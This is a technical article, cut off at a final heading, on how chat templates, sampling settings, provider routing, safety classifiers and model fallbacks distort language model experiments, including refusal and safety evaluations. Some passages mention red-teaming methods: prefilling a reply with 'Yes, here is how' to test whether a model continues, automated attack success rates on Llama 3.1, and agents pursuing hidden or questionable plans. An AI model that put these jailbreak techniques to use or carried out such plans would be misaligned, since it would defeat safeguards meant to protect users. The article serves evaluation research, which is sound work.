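# How Inference Settings, Sampling and Tokenization Change the Results of Language Model Experiments

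## From a prompt to a measured result

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To generate text, software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Running a model after training has set its weights (the numbers inside the network) is called inference. Researchers run inference to find out which questions a model answers correctly, which requests it refuses, which values its answers express and whether it could help somebody build a weapon. They give the model many questions, label the replies and report a number, such as 82 percent correct or 33 percent complied.

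Turning a test question into a score takes several steps, each with its own settings. One program wraps the question in markers, another splits it into tokens, a server picks each token of the reply partly at random, and a script searches the reply for the answer. A change at any of these steps can change the score even when the model and the questions stay the same. The inference configuration is everything that determines an output besides the model's weights and the test items.

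One item from a refusal experiment is short enough to follow by hand. It describes a request and ends with the question, "Would you help with this request? Answer yes or no." The researcher wants to know how often the model answers yes.

### One item, step by step

The item starts as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. Here there is one user message, perhaps preceded by a system prompt, which sets the model's task and tone. The network cannot take a list as input, so a chat template turns the messages into a single string, with special markers where each message begins and ends and, usually, a last marker that opens the assistant's reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library for running models, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence. Without the last marker, it may continue the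 user's message instead of answering it. On this item, it could follow "Answer yes or no" with "and explain your reasoning".

A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, chunks of text that are often words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its index number in a fixed vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example question "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" With a two-sentence system prompt and the role markers in front of it, the string is 29 tokens long, and only eight of those belong to the question. The network converts each index into a vector, passes the vectors through its layers and produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

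Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which can hold more than a hundred thousand tokens in a real model. Jurafsky and Martin use a teaching example with only four tokens, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Suppose the reply to the refusal item can open with "No", "Yes", "I" or "It", and that these tokens have the same four logits, in that order. Softmax gives "No" a probability of 0.44, "Yes" 0.33, "I" 0.15 and "It" 0.08.

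To sample a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "No", one between 0.44 and 0.77 selects "Yes", one between 0.77 and 0.92 selects "I", and anything higher selects "It". The seed is the starting value of the random number generator, so using the same seed produces the same random numbers. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "No". Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, and lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, while raising it does the opposite.

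The chosen token goes at the end of the string, and the network runs again on the longer string. This loop ends when the model produces a stop token, which marks the end of a reply, or when the reply reaches a token limit. After "No" there may be only a full stop and the stop token. "I" may become "I can't help with that", and "It" may become "It would be wrong to help". Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the same loop produces hundreds or thousands of tokens before the yes or no.

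The tokenizer joins the tokens back into text, and the server returns it. Answer extraction then finds the yes or no in the text, a scoring rule turns yes into 1 and no into 0, and the average over all the items is the result that goes into the paper. The program that sends out the items, collects the replies and scores them is called the harness. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a harness called Inspect, which builds every evaluation from a dataset of test items, a "solver" that obtains a reply to each item and a "scorer" that marks the replies. The solver may be a single call to the model, or it may be an agent that uses tools over many turns and so repeats the whole path from messages to text many times for a single item.

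### Distribution, draw and reading

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. If "No" has a probability of 0.44, the full stop after it 0.9 and the stop token after that 0.95, the reply "No." has a probability of about 0.38. Every possible reply has such a probability, so a model with a given prompt and settings defines a probability distribution over replies. An experiment draws replies from that distribution, and the harness reads them.

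A setting changes the distribution if it alters how probable any returned text is. Prompt wording, the chat template, reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) all do this. Temperature does too, although software usually lists it as a "sampling parameter". At a temperature of 0.1, the four logits above give "No" a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" 0.05, so the expected share of yes answers falls from 33 percent to 5 percent. A token limit also changes the distribution, because it replaces long replies with truncated ones.

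The draw is the particular reply sampled from the distribution. It depends on the seed and on how many samples the researcher takes. A researcher who puts the refusal item to the model once will get a plain "Yes" a third of the time, and will learn little about the item from a single reply. A seed repeats a draw only if the logits also repeat, and rounding in the server's arithmetic can shift them slightly between runs. Some providers (the companies whose servers run the model) do not offer a seed.

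The reading is everything that happens to the text after it is generated: extraction, grading, averaging, and the treatment of replies that fit no label. In the example, 23 percent of replies open with "I" or "It" and contain neither a yes nor a no. Suppose that all of them are refusals in a full sentence. A harness that counts them as "no" reports 33 percent compliance, while one that drops them reports 0.33 / 0.77, or 43 percent, from the same replies. A harness that asks again until it gets a yes or no also ends up at 43 percent, but the error then comes partly from the draw, because the harness discards some draws based on their content.

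*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses a coarser division, separating the generation of outputs from their evaluation. The Network, which joins nine countries and the European Union, wants scoring to be the same for every model. It accepts more variation in generation, because a model's poor results with an unsuitable prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

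I think the finer division earns its keep, because the remedies differ.

Drawing more samples reduces the uncertainty that comes from random sampling, but the researcher still has to decide which distribution the question is about, such as the model at temperature 1 or at 0, with or without the developer's system prompt. Errors in reading the replies are the easiest to fix. If the harness kept the full replies, the researcher can score them again without rerunning the model.

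### Why the errors are silent

Unlike most scientific software, the steps above rarely raise an error when they receive the wrong input, because each accepts almost anything of the right type. A tokenizer will encode any string, including one with every marker doubled. The network produces logits for any sequence of tokens, however little it resembles the training data. Softmax always returns probabilities that add up to 1, and sampling from them always yields a token. An extraction script returns a label or a default value, and even if the labels are wrong, their average is still a plausible-looking number between 0 and 1.

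A damaged prompt is also hard to notice from the generated text, because the model can still write fluent sentences. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, the article that introduced templates to the company's library, describes the usual result of a wrong format as "severe, silent performance degradation". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists wrong templates, quantization and bugs in the inference engine (the software that runs the model) as faults that are hard to detect from aggregate results.

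Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, met several such faults when it compared providers of the same open models. On one route, the reasoning-effort setting never arrived correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies before reaching the token limit. A harness can also hide explicit errors by scoring them as wrong answers. For this comparison, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then scored it as wrong, so an overloaded server looked like a weaker model. It did this deliberately to test the providers, and does not normally do so for its published scores. If a harness does this by default without telling its users, they may mistake server failures for wrong answers from the model.

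An attentive researcher will suspect a fault if three effort levels produce identical scores, but not if a faulty setup scores 61 percent where the correct one would have scored 68. The only way to find the second fault is to read the exact string that went into the model and the exact text that came out.

### Random error and bias

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on item i as

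sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the average score that the item would get over endlessly many draws and εᵢ is the luck of this particular draw, which averages out to zero. For the refusal item xᵢ is 0.33 and any single score is 0 or 1. If the n items are themselves a random sample from some larger population of questions, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n

The first term comes from the choice of items, and the second comes from random variation in the sampled answers, where σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ. Both shrink as n grows. Asking each item K times divides only the second term by K. Whether to count the first term depends on the research question, so NIST, the US standards institute, treats accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions as separate quantities.

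All of this is random error. Bias needs another term:

sᵢ = xᵢ + bᵢ + εᵢ

Here bᵢ is the amount by which the actual configuration shifts the item's average score away from what the intended configuration would give. Taking more samples does not reduce it. If every item has the probabilities in the example, the harness that drops full-sentence refusals reports about 43 percent, however many items it runs. With 100 items, the 95 percent confidence interval is plus or minus 11 points, which still includes the correct 33 percent. With 10,000 items, the interval is plus or minus 1 point and excludes the correct value. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that the choice of prompt and of grader (a model that judges another model's output) has the same effect. As the data grow, a conventional confidence interval narrows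 around the average for one particular configuration, so it more often misses the broader quantity being estimated.

Experimenters can also replace random error with bias without noticing. Greedy decoding returns "No" on the refusal item every time, so the item scores 0, whereas its average score under sampling is 0.33. This is one reason Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

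Experimenters sometimes take comfort in the thought that they only care about differences. If the same bias affects both conditions, it cancels:

(x_A + b_A) − (x_B + b_B) = (x_A − x_B) + (b_A − b_B)

This reassurance holds only if b_A equals b_B. Suppose models A and B both comply with 33 percent of requests. A always refuses with a bare "No", while B uses a full sentence in about a third of its refusals. A harness that drops full-sentence refusals reports 33 percent compliance for A and 43 percent for B, so a reader concludes that B is less cautious, although the models differ only in how they phrase refusals. Any treatment that changes the style or length of replies, such as further training, a persona in the system prompt or a higher reasoning effort, can create a false effect in this way.

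Messing came close to measuring a false effect of this kind on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four wordings of the prompt, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it hit the token limit. Messing excluded that wording, because scoring the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70 percent.

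Using identical settings in two conditions can still bias their scores by different amounts. Suppose an extraction script misses one in five correct answers from every model. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent then scores 72 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 50 percent scores 40 percent, so the measured gap is 32 points instead of 40.

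## Choosing a model endpoint and finding out which settings it accepts

The settings a researcher can change depend on where the model runs. If the developer has published the weights, a researcher can run the model on their own machines. They can also send requests to the developer's API (application programming interface), the service that lets programs use a model. Or they can use a third-party provider, either directly or through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several providers. An endpoint is the address at which a service accepts requests for a particular model.

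| Route | What the researcher can set | What they can see | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware (published weights only) | Everything, including the chat template, seed, quantization and engine version | The exact input string, every output token and its log probability | The whole configuration, for as long as they keep the files |
| Developer's API | The messages and the options that the developer still accepts | The reply, a stop reason and token counts | The request, but not the state of the servers behind it |
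| Third-party provider or aggregator | Whatever the particular provider supports | The reply, and sometimes the provider's quantization | The request, and the provider only if they fix it |

Running a model oneself gives the most control but also the most opportunities for error. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) describes having to choose a serving framework and a quantization level for models on a laptop, without being able to say how much the quantization reduces quality. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts an attempt to reproduce the tool calling of Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, on the vLLM inference engine. It advises using copies of the model whose chat templates are newer than a particular revision. Epoch AI reports that even the way an operator splits a model across several processors has a small but measurable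 effect on scores.

### What the frontier interfaces refuse

The strongest closed models run only on servers that their developers control or license, and the developers have been removing settings. The removed settings include top-k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. They also include prefill (text that the researcher places at the start of the model's reply), fixed budgets of thinking tokens, and forced tool use, which makes the model call a function such as a search tool instead of answering in text.

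Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* give the current rules on which settings these models accept.

| Model | Sampling settings | Reasoning | Other refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Requests should omit temperature, top-p and top-k; some values return an error | Always on; a request to turn it off or to fix a budget returns an error | Prefill; forced tool use; thinking sent back after an edit to earlier turns |
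| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same limits as Opus 5 on temperature, top-p and top-k | Always on, with the same errors | Prefill; forced tool use; in some cases, thinking sent back after an edit |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No temperature or top-p | No effort level "none" | Log probabilities |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p only at effort "none" | Effort "none" available | Log probabilities, except at effort "none" |

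The prefill and sampling entries for Opus 5.5 are inferences. The migration guide lists both restrictions for Opus 5, and the list of changes in Opus 5.5 does not include their removal. The reference for Anthropic's client library also states that models released after Opus 4.6 do not accept top-k or support setting top-p.

An endpoint may accept the settings used in a pilot run but return an error for others that the experiment needs. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the page for that model on Amazon's cloud, requires temperature to be 1.0 or left unset, and top-p to be at least 0.99 but just under 1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* restricts top-p to 0.99 and forbids sending it together with a temperature. A pilot run at temperature 1.0 therefore succeeds, and the researcher discovers the restriction only when the temperature sweep begins.

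When an endpoint restricts its settings, the most obvious experiments researchers lose are temperature sweeps and greedy decoding. Without log probabilities, they also can't score an answer by the probability the model gave it. Anthropic's *Create a Message Batch* explains that prefill makes the reply continue directly from the researcher's text. Safety researchers could use it to start a reply with "Yes, here is how" and see whether the model continued or backed out, but they can no longer do this with Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5.

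Researchers can no longer compare results with reasoning on and off on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the model in the prompt not to reason may not work. Anthropic found that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. The comparison is still possible on the GPT-6 models that offer "none" as a reasoning setting, but those models accept a temperature only at "none", so a researcher who runs the no-reasoning condition at temperature 0 changes both reasoning and temperature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an intermediate setting that turns off the thinking before the answer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

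Some experiments force a model to report its choice through a tool so that every reply has a label. Without forced tool use, the model can answer in text, and the replies made through the tool are then only a selected sample of all replies.

The rule on edited turns affects experiments on agents. Claude models return their reasoning in thinking blocks, which the harness sends back on later turns so that the model can build on it. On Fable 5.2, a block is valid only if the system prompt, tools and messages before it are unchanged. If a researcher stops an agent halfway, deletes an earlier sentence about monitoring and lets the agent continue, the request fails. The researcher can have the API drop the affected blocks, but the edited run then lacks their reasoning as well as the deleted sentence. A fair control would remove the same blocks from the unedited run.

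Replication by another laboratory is harder to get right because the API can drop part of a stored conversation without returning an error. Fable 5.2's thinking blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked account. If a second team replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the request succeeds, but the API drops the blocks and the model continues without its earlier reasoning. An optional header makes the API list what it dropped.

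### Rejected settings and ignored settings

A setting that the service accepts but ignores can produce a false finding, which is worse than losing an hour to an error. Anthropic's own API returns an error if Claude Opus 4.7 is given a temperature other than the default, but through OpenRouter the same setting is "silently ignored". A temperature sweep through OpenRouter would therefore show no effect, and the researcher could report that the model's refusals do not depend on temperature when the temperature had never changed.

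OpenRouter also ignored its own `reasoning.effort` field on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026. Earlier experiments that used the field to compare effort levels on those models were therefore running every condition at the same setting. On older Claude models, "xhigh" and "max" both fall back to "high", so all three levels give the same setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists thinking budgets as accepted but ignored.

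Documentation can conflict about a model's default settings. The Sonnet 5 guide says that a request must turn reasoning on, while OpenRouter's page on Opus 5 says that both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 reason by default. A researcher has to check the reply to find out whether the model reasoned on a given request.

Client software can also suppress the error for an unsupported setting. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* explains that this popular library raises an exception when a model does not support a setting, unless the user sets `drop_params=True`, in which case the library removes the setting and sends the request anyway. People use this option to run one script on many models, which is also when the settings are most likely to differ.

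An aggregator adds variation because it can send requests to different providers. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that each request goes to a randomly chosen provider, with weights based on price, speed, reliability and similar measurements, and that these weights can change within minutes. By default, a request can go to a provider that doesn't support one of its settings and ignores that setting. A single run may therefore mix replies at the requested temperature with replies at the default.

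Suppose one provider's copy of a model complies with 33 percent of requests, and another provider's copy complies with 43 percent because of some fault. If the first provider serves 70 percent of the traffic and the second serves the rest, the measured rate is 36 percent. If those shares reverse before the second condition runs, that condition shows 40 percent with no change in the treatment.

The experimental treatment can also change which providers serve the requests. OpenRouter sends a request with a token limit only to providers that support replies of that length, and it prefers providers that support tools when the request contains tools. An experiment that compares a model with and without tools may therefore be comparing two groups of providers. Experimenters can avoid this by naming a single provider with `only`, setting `allow_fallbacks` to false and `require_parameters` to true,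 and filtering by quantization where the provider discloses it.

### How much providers differ

Epoch AI measured the differences by running the same open models through many providers and changing nothing else. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905. The test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each provider, fewer than the usual 8 to 32, and scored requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers.

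Scores differed between providers for every model, by amounts that varied from model to model.

| Fault | Where Epoch AI met it | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors, especially on GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | Mainly Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow | Wrong answers under this scoring rule |
| Empty or cut-off replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) | Missing answers |
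| A lower token limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | Reasoning that stops before the answer |
| A token limit too low for the task | Novita, SiliconFlow, Cerebras, on gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens | Epoch AI left these providers out |
| Reasoning effort lost on the way from OpenRouter | Amazon Bedrock, on gpt-oss | The same performance at low, medium and high |

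A few replies also hit a ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated part of its text until it reached the token limit. Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is awkward for safety evaluators, who want results on a new model within days of its release.

Server errors lowered the scores, so the experiment is better evidence of faults than of how the providers rank. GPQA-Diamond is also too small to separate close scores. The average score of gpt-oss-120b varied between 74 and 80 percent across different prompts and temperatures, and Epoch AI saw variation in the same range with a fixed implementation.

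Larger gaps have turned up elsewhere. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per provider on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with reasoning effort set to high. In the firm's chart, which Willison republished, six providers each had a median score of 93.3 percent, Amazon had 83.3, Microsoft's Azure had 80.0 and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, had 36.7. A Microsoft engineer traced Azure's score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Azure fixed the problem within days and then scored 93.3 percent.

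The request format can also affect benchmark scores. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with the company's own API format than with the common format modelled on OpenAI's.

### Auditing an endpoint

Moonshot AI responded to faults of this kind with a public test, the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API, looking at the tool calls and at why each reply ended. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader successor, which checks how a provider processes images, whether tool calls occur when they should and have a valid format, and whether long mathematical answers are still accurate. It includes long answers because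 they expose quantization damage and memory-cache bugs that short benchmarks don't reveal.

A provider's copy of a model can pass such a test and still refuse more or less often than a trusted copy. To check for this, a researcher can sample many replies to the same items from the endpoint and from the trusted copy, then test whether one distribution could have produced both samples. On the refusal item, the researcher needs about 370 replies from each source to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a yes rate of 33 percent from one of 43 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. A significant difference shows that the endpoints differ, but not why. A null result applies only to the property tested, since two copies can have the same yes rate and still produce very different explanations.

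There are also methods for detecting a provider's quantization level and perhaps its deployment bugs. Epoch AI notes that these methods need a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's inference engine and access to settings such as the seed. They therefore work only on open models. With a closed model, an outsider can only compare the endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior or with that of another company's endpoint for the same model.

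The developer's API is the natural reference, but it can also fail. InfoQ (2025), citing Anthropic's postmortem, reported that three bugs overlapped on the company's servers in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for a different context length, affecting 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration corrupted outputs from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28 and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. A compiler bug in the step that selects the most likely tokens affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

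The symptoms included odd characters and broken code, and Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. Whatever the cause, two experimental conditions run a week apart could have had different rates of corruption under the same model name. The routing error alone could have changed a refusal rate by up to 16 percentage points in its worst hour, which is larger than many published effects.

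### Refusals that the model did not write

Developers now place safety classifiers around some models. These separate systems examine requests and replies and can stop them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, with the stop reason "refusal" and often no text. Another field gives a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models). Harmless security, biology and machine-learning work can also trigger the classifiers. AWS describes refusal rates on Fable 5 as "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models.

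Suppose a researcher sends 100 risky requests. The classifier blocks 20, and the model complies with 40 of the other 80. The service's compliance rate is 40 percent, and the model's is 50 percent on the requests that reached it. The model's rate on all 100 would be between 40 and 60 percent, because nobody knows how it would have responded to the blocked ones. A paper about the safety of a deployed product needs the service's rate, while one about the model's values needs the model's rate on all 100 requests and can report only the range.

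The stop reason does not always show whether a classifier or the model itself refused. According to Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5, both kinds of refusal can carry the same stop reason, and the category identifies the classifier. A refusal with no category is therefore ambiguous. A classifier can also intervene after the model has begun a helpful reply.

UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for Inspect, warns that a blocked attempt usually scores zero, like a real failure. In a test of dangerous capability, this can make the model look safer than it is. Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option turns each block into an error, but with the default error handling the first one stops the whole evaluation. The option can also cover the grader, which matters when the grader has to read harmful text.

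One category, "reasoning_extraction", covers a common experimental method, which is asking the model to write out its reasoning in a scratchpad, a tagged section or a JSON field. If only one condition uses a scratchpad, its extra refusals may come from this classifier, and the researcher may mistakenly conclude that reasoning makes the model more cautious. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or reading the summarized thinking instead.

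A blocked request can also go to another model. According to Anthropic's help pages, this happens automatically in the company's apps and in Claude Code, its coding agent, but on the API only if the user turns it on. For Fable 5.2, the permitted substitutes are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The switch affects the items a safety researcher cares about most, so a score labelled "Fable 5.2" may include Opus 4.8's answers to the dangerous questions.

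Anthropic marks the handover in the response, which also names the model that answered. For about an hour after a handover, though, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute without the marker. The API identifies a conversation by a hash of its opening, so repeated samples of one item might also go straight to the substitute. When a harness streams the reply, the substitute continues from the first model's partial text, so a single answer contains text from both models. Inspect records which model served each reply and counts the fallbacks for each item.

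### Checks before the first run

Most of these faults show up in a pilot of a few dozen requests.

1. Look up what the model accepts. Anthropic's Models API reports the available thinking modes and the permitted fallback models.
2. Send each setting once with an impossible value, such as a temperature of 50. If the request succeeds, something on the route is discarding or altering the setting. An error shows only that something checked the value.
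3. Test that each setting has an effect. Run twenty hard items at the lowest and the highest effort and compare the number of output tokens. This comparison would probably have exposed the faults at Azure and Bedrock.
4. Fix the provider, turn off fallbacks, and confirm from each response which company and which model answered.
5. Request one reply close to the longest that the experiment needs, and check why it ended.
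6. Reproduce a published score for the same model. With an open model, also compare a sample of replies with the developer's API, unless the test items must stay private.
7. Run the riskiest items first and count the stop reasons by condition, keeping classifier refusals, model refusals and server errors apart.
8. Alternate the conditions request by request, so that a server fault on one afternoon affects both.

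## Formatting the conversation: chat templates, system prompts and special tokens

With the endpoint fixed, formatting is the first step a test item goes through. An open-weight model comes with its chat template as a file, so a researcher can print the exact formatted text. The table shows the input to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, for the refusal item with a short system prompt. The table describes the markers in words, but each marker is a single token in the model's vocabulary.

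| Order | Piece of the string | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-text marker | Start token |
| 2 | Header-opening marker, the word "system", header-closing marker, blank line | Role marker |
| 3 | "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024" | Text that the template adds |
| 4 | "You are a careful assistant." | The researcher's system message |
| 5 | End-of-turn marker | Ends the system message |
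| 6 | Header-opening marker, the word "user", header-closing marker, blank line | Role marker |
| 7 | The request, then "Would you help with this request? Answer yes or no." | The test item |
| 8 | End-of-turn marker | Ends the user's message |
| 9 | Header-opening marker, the word "assistant", header-closing marker, blank line | Cue for the reply |

The researcher wrote only rows 4 and 7. The markers are special tokens, which have their own vocabulary entries and don't result from tokenizing ordinary prose. The model learned during chat training to answer after this pattern, and other models learned different patterns. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model but use different markers.

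### Breaking the string

Without a template, the model receives row 7 and perhaps a start token. A chat model will often answer anyway, because the text looks like a question, but its behavior can differ. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, gave Meta's Llama 2-Chat 400 harmful requests. The model gave a fully harmful answer to 2.75 percent of them in a minimal chat template and to 11.75 percent in a plain-text format without the chat markers. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 20 to 15 percent. The template is easy to omit because in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source tool, users have to add both the chat template and the system prompt as command options.

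If a prompt is formatted with another model's template, the tokenizer has no vocabulary entries for the foreign markers and splits each one into several ordinary tokens, such as a bracket, a bar and a fragment of a word. The model then treats them as odd punctuation. It may also imitate them and never produce the stop token that the engine checks for, so replies run on to the token limit. The mismatch is visible in a printout of the token IDs, where a foreign marker appears as several numbers instead of one.

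A doubled start token usually comes from two programs that each add one. In *two BOS token id is right?*, a thread about Llama 3.1, hpsun found that the first two numbers in the input were both 128000, the start token. Another user could not reproduce this because their code formatted and tokenized the messages in one step, which gave a sequence beginning 128000, 128006, 9125, 128007, 271 (rows 1 and 2 of the table). *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* traces the same fault in another model to a template that writes the token and a tokenizer setting that adds it again.

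Hugging Face warns that duplicate special tokens hurt performance but gives no figure, and the damage probably varies between models. Setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing a string that already has its template prevents the duplication. If the string has no template, the same setting leaves it without a start token. A Llama 3.1 chat prompt with this fault begins with token ID 128006. The effect can range from nothing noticeable to incoherent text, depending on how consistently the model's training data included a start token.

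If row 9 is missing, the string stops after the user's message, and the model has to write the next header itself. It often writes "assistant" and then a normal reply. A script that checks the first word of the reply then finds "assistant" instead of "No". The model may also write "user" and invent another question. Some models, including older Llama chat models, have no separate cue, so the setting that adds one does nothing.

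Prefill, where the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, can cause a related fault. Many open models still accept it, although the newest closed ones do not. If a conversation ends with an assistant message, Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline continues that message. On a reasoning model, prefilling the answer also closes the reasoning block before generation begins, so starting every reply with "Answer:" to simplify extraction turns the reasoning off.

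A researcher can find these faults by decoding the token numbers that the engine received, one at a time. The engine's own log is the best source for them, because a chat endpoint adds a second template around a string that already has one. Decoding also exposes differences that a reader would miss in the text. Hamel's *Tokenization Gotchas* compared the same five-message chat in Hugging Face's library and in Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning models, and found an extra space after the start token in one of them. Training with one program and testing with the other would have caused a small mismatch in every item. With a closed model, the only comparable evidence is the input token count that the API reports. A count far above the item's own length suggests added text.

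### Text that the template adds

The dates in row 3 appear even when the researcher supplies no system message, so a "no system prompt" condition on Llama 3.1 still contains a system turn. That turn also gives the current date as July 26, 2024, which matters for questions about recent events and perhaps for tests of whether a model notices that a scenario is artificial. If a template fills in the real date instead, a replication a month later uses a different prompt.

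Chat templates differ between model families and between generations of the same family. Templates for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, used to insert a default system message if the researcher left it out, but from Qwen3 on there is no default. A comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 "without a system prompt" therefore changes the prompt along with the model. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system message of OpenAI's gpt-oss contains the reasoning effort, the knowledge cutoff and the built-in tools, and there is a separate "developer" role. Because a program has to write the reasoning effort into the prompt as a line of text, providers could lose it without causing an error, which helps explain how such omissions happen.

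Added text can greatly change results. When Lyu and colleagues put Meta's recommended safety prompt in front of the chat format, Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful answers fell from 2.75 percent to zero, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 20 to 6.5 percent. A system message can also make a model look less safe. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 77 or 85 percent of the time, depending on the version of the chat template and token filter, and 47 percent of the time without a system message.

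Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by sending an explicit system message in every condition and printing the formatted prompt. Some templates treat an empty system message differently from a missing one, so both are worth printing.

### Reasoning that disappears between turns

In a multi-turn conversation, the template reformats the whole history for each new reply and may leave parts out. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that Qwen3's template keeps only the reasoning that comes after the latest user message that is not a tool result. An agent therefore keeps its reasoning through twenty tool calls but loses it when the user writes again.

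The rule for keeping earlier reasoning can change between versions. Fireworks AI's *thinking history* lists the defaults for three releases of GLM, another open model family. GLM 5.1 and 5.2 clear earlier reasoning by default, and GLM 5.3 preserves it. If an agent carries out a hidden plan more persistently on 5.3 than on 5.2, the cause may be the new weights, or it may be that the plan is still in the model's context. GLM 5.1's template can also change the markers around an earlier reply after a later one arrives. The string at the end of such a conversation can therefore differ from the model's input at earlier turns, so a researcher needs to save the string at every turn.

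The interface can also drop reasoning. MiniMax, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes many complaints about its M2 model to OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format, which has no way to send reasoning back in the next request. MiniMax (2025) reports that M2 scored 87 on the customer-service test Tau² when earlier reasoning was kept and 64 when it was dropped, the same gap that Epoch AI cited. The scores were 44.0 and 31.4 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and 75.7 and 67.9 on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. They were closer on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software bugs to fix, at 69.4 and 67.2. These are MiniMax's own figures for a model it trained to rely on earlier reasoning, so other models may lose less. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* notes that discarding reasoning is common with simpler reasoning models.

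Passing a conversation from one Claude model to another can have the same effect. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 can read the thinking blocks of Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 cannot read those of Fable 5.2. The API silently drops the unreadable blocks, as it does with blocks from an unlinked account. Suppose a researcher tests whether each model will continue a questionable plan that the other began, by switching models halfway through a task. Fable 5.2 would see the reasoning behind the plan, while Opus 5.5 would see only the visible text and tool calls. A difference in their behavior could come from this missing reasoning, so it would not show that one model is more willing to go along with the plan.

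### A base model that did better without a template

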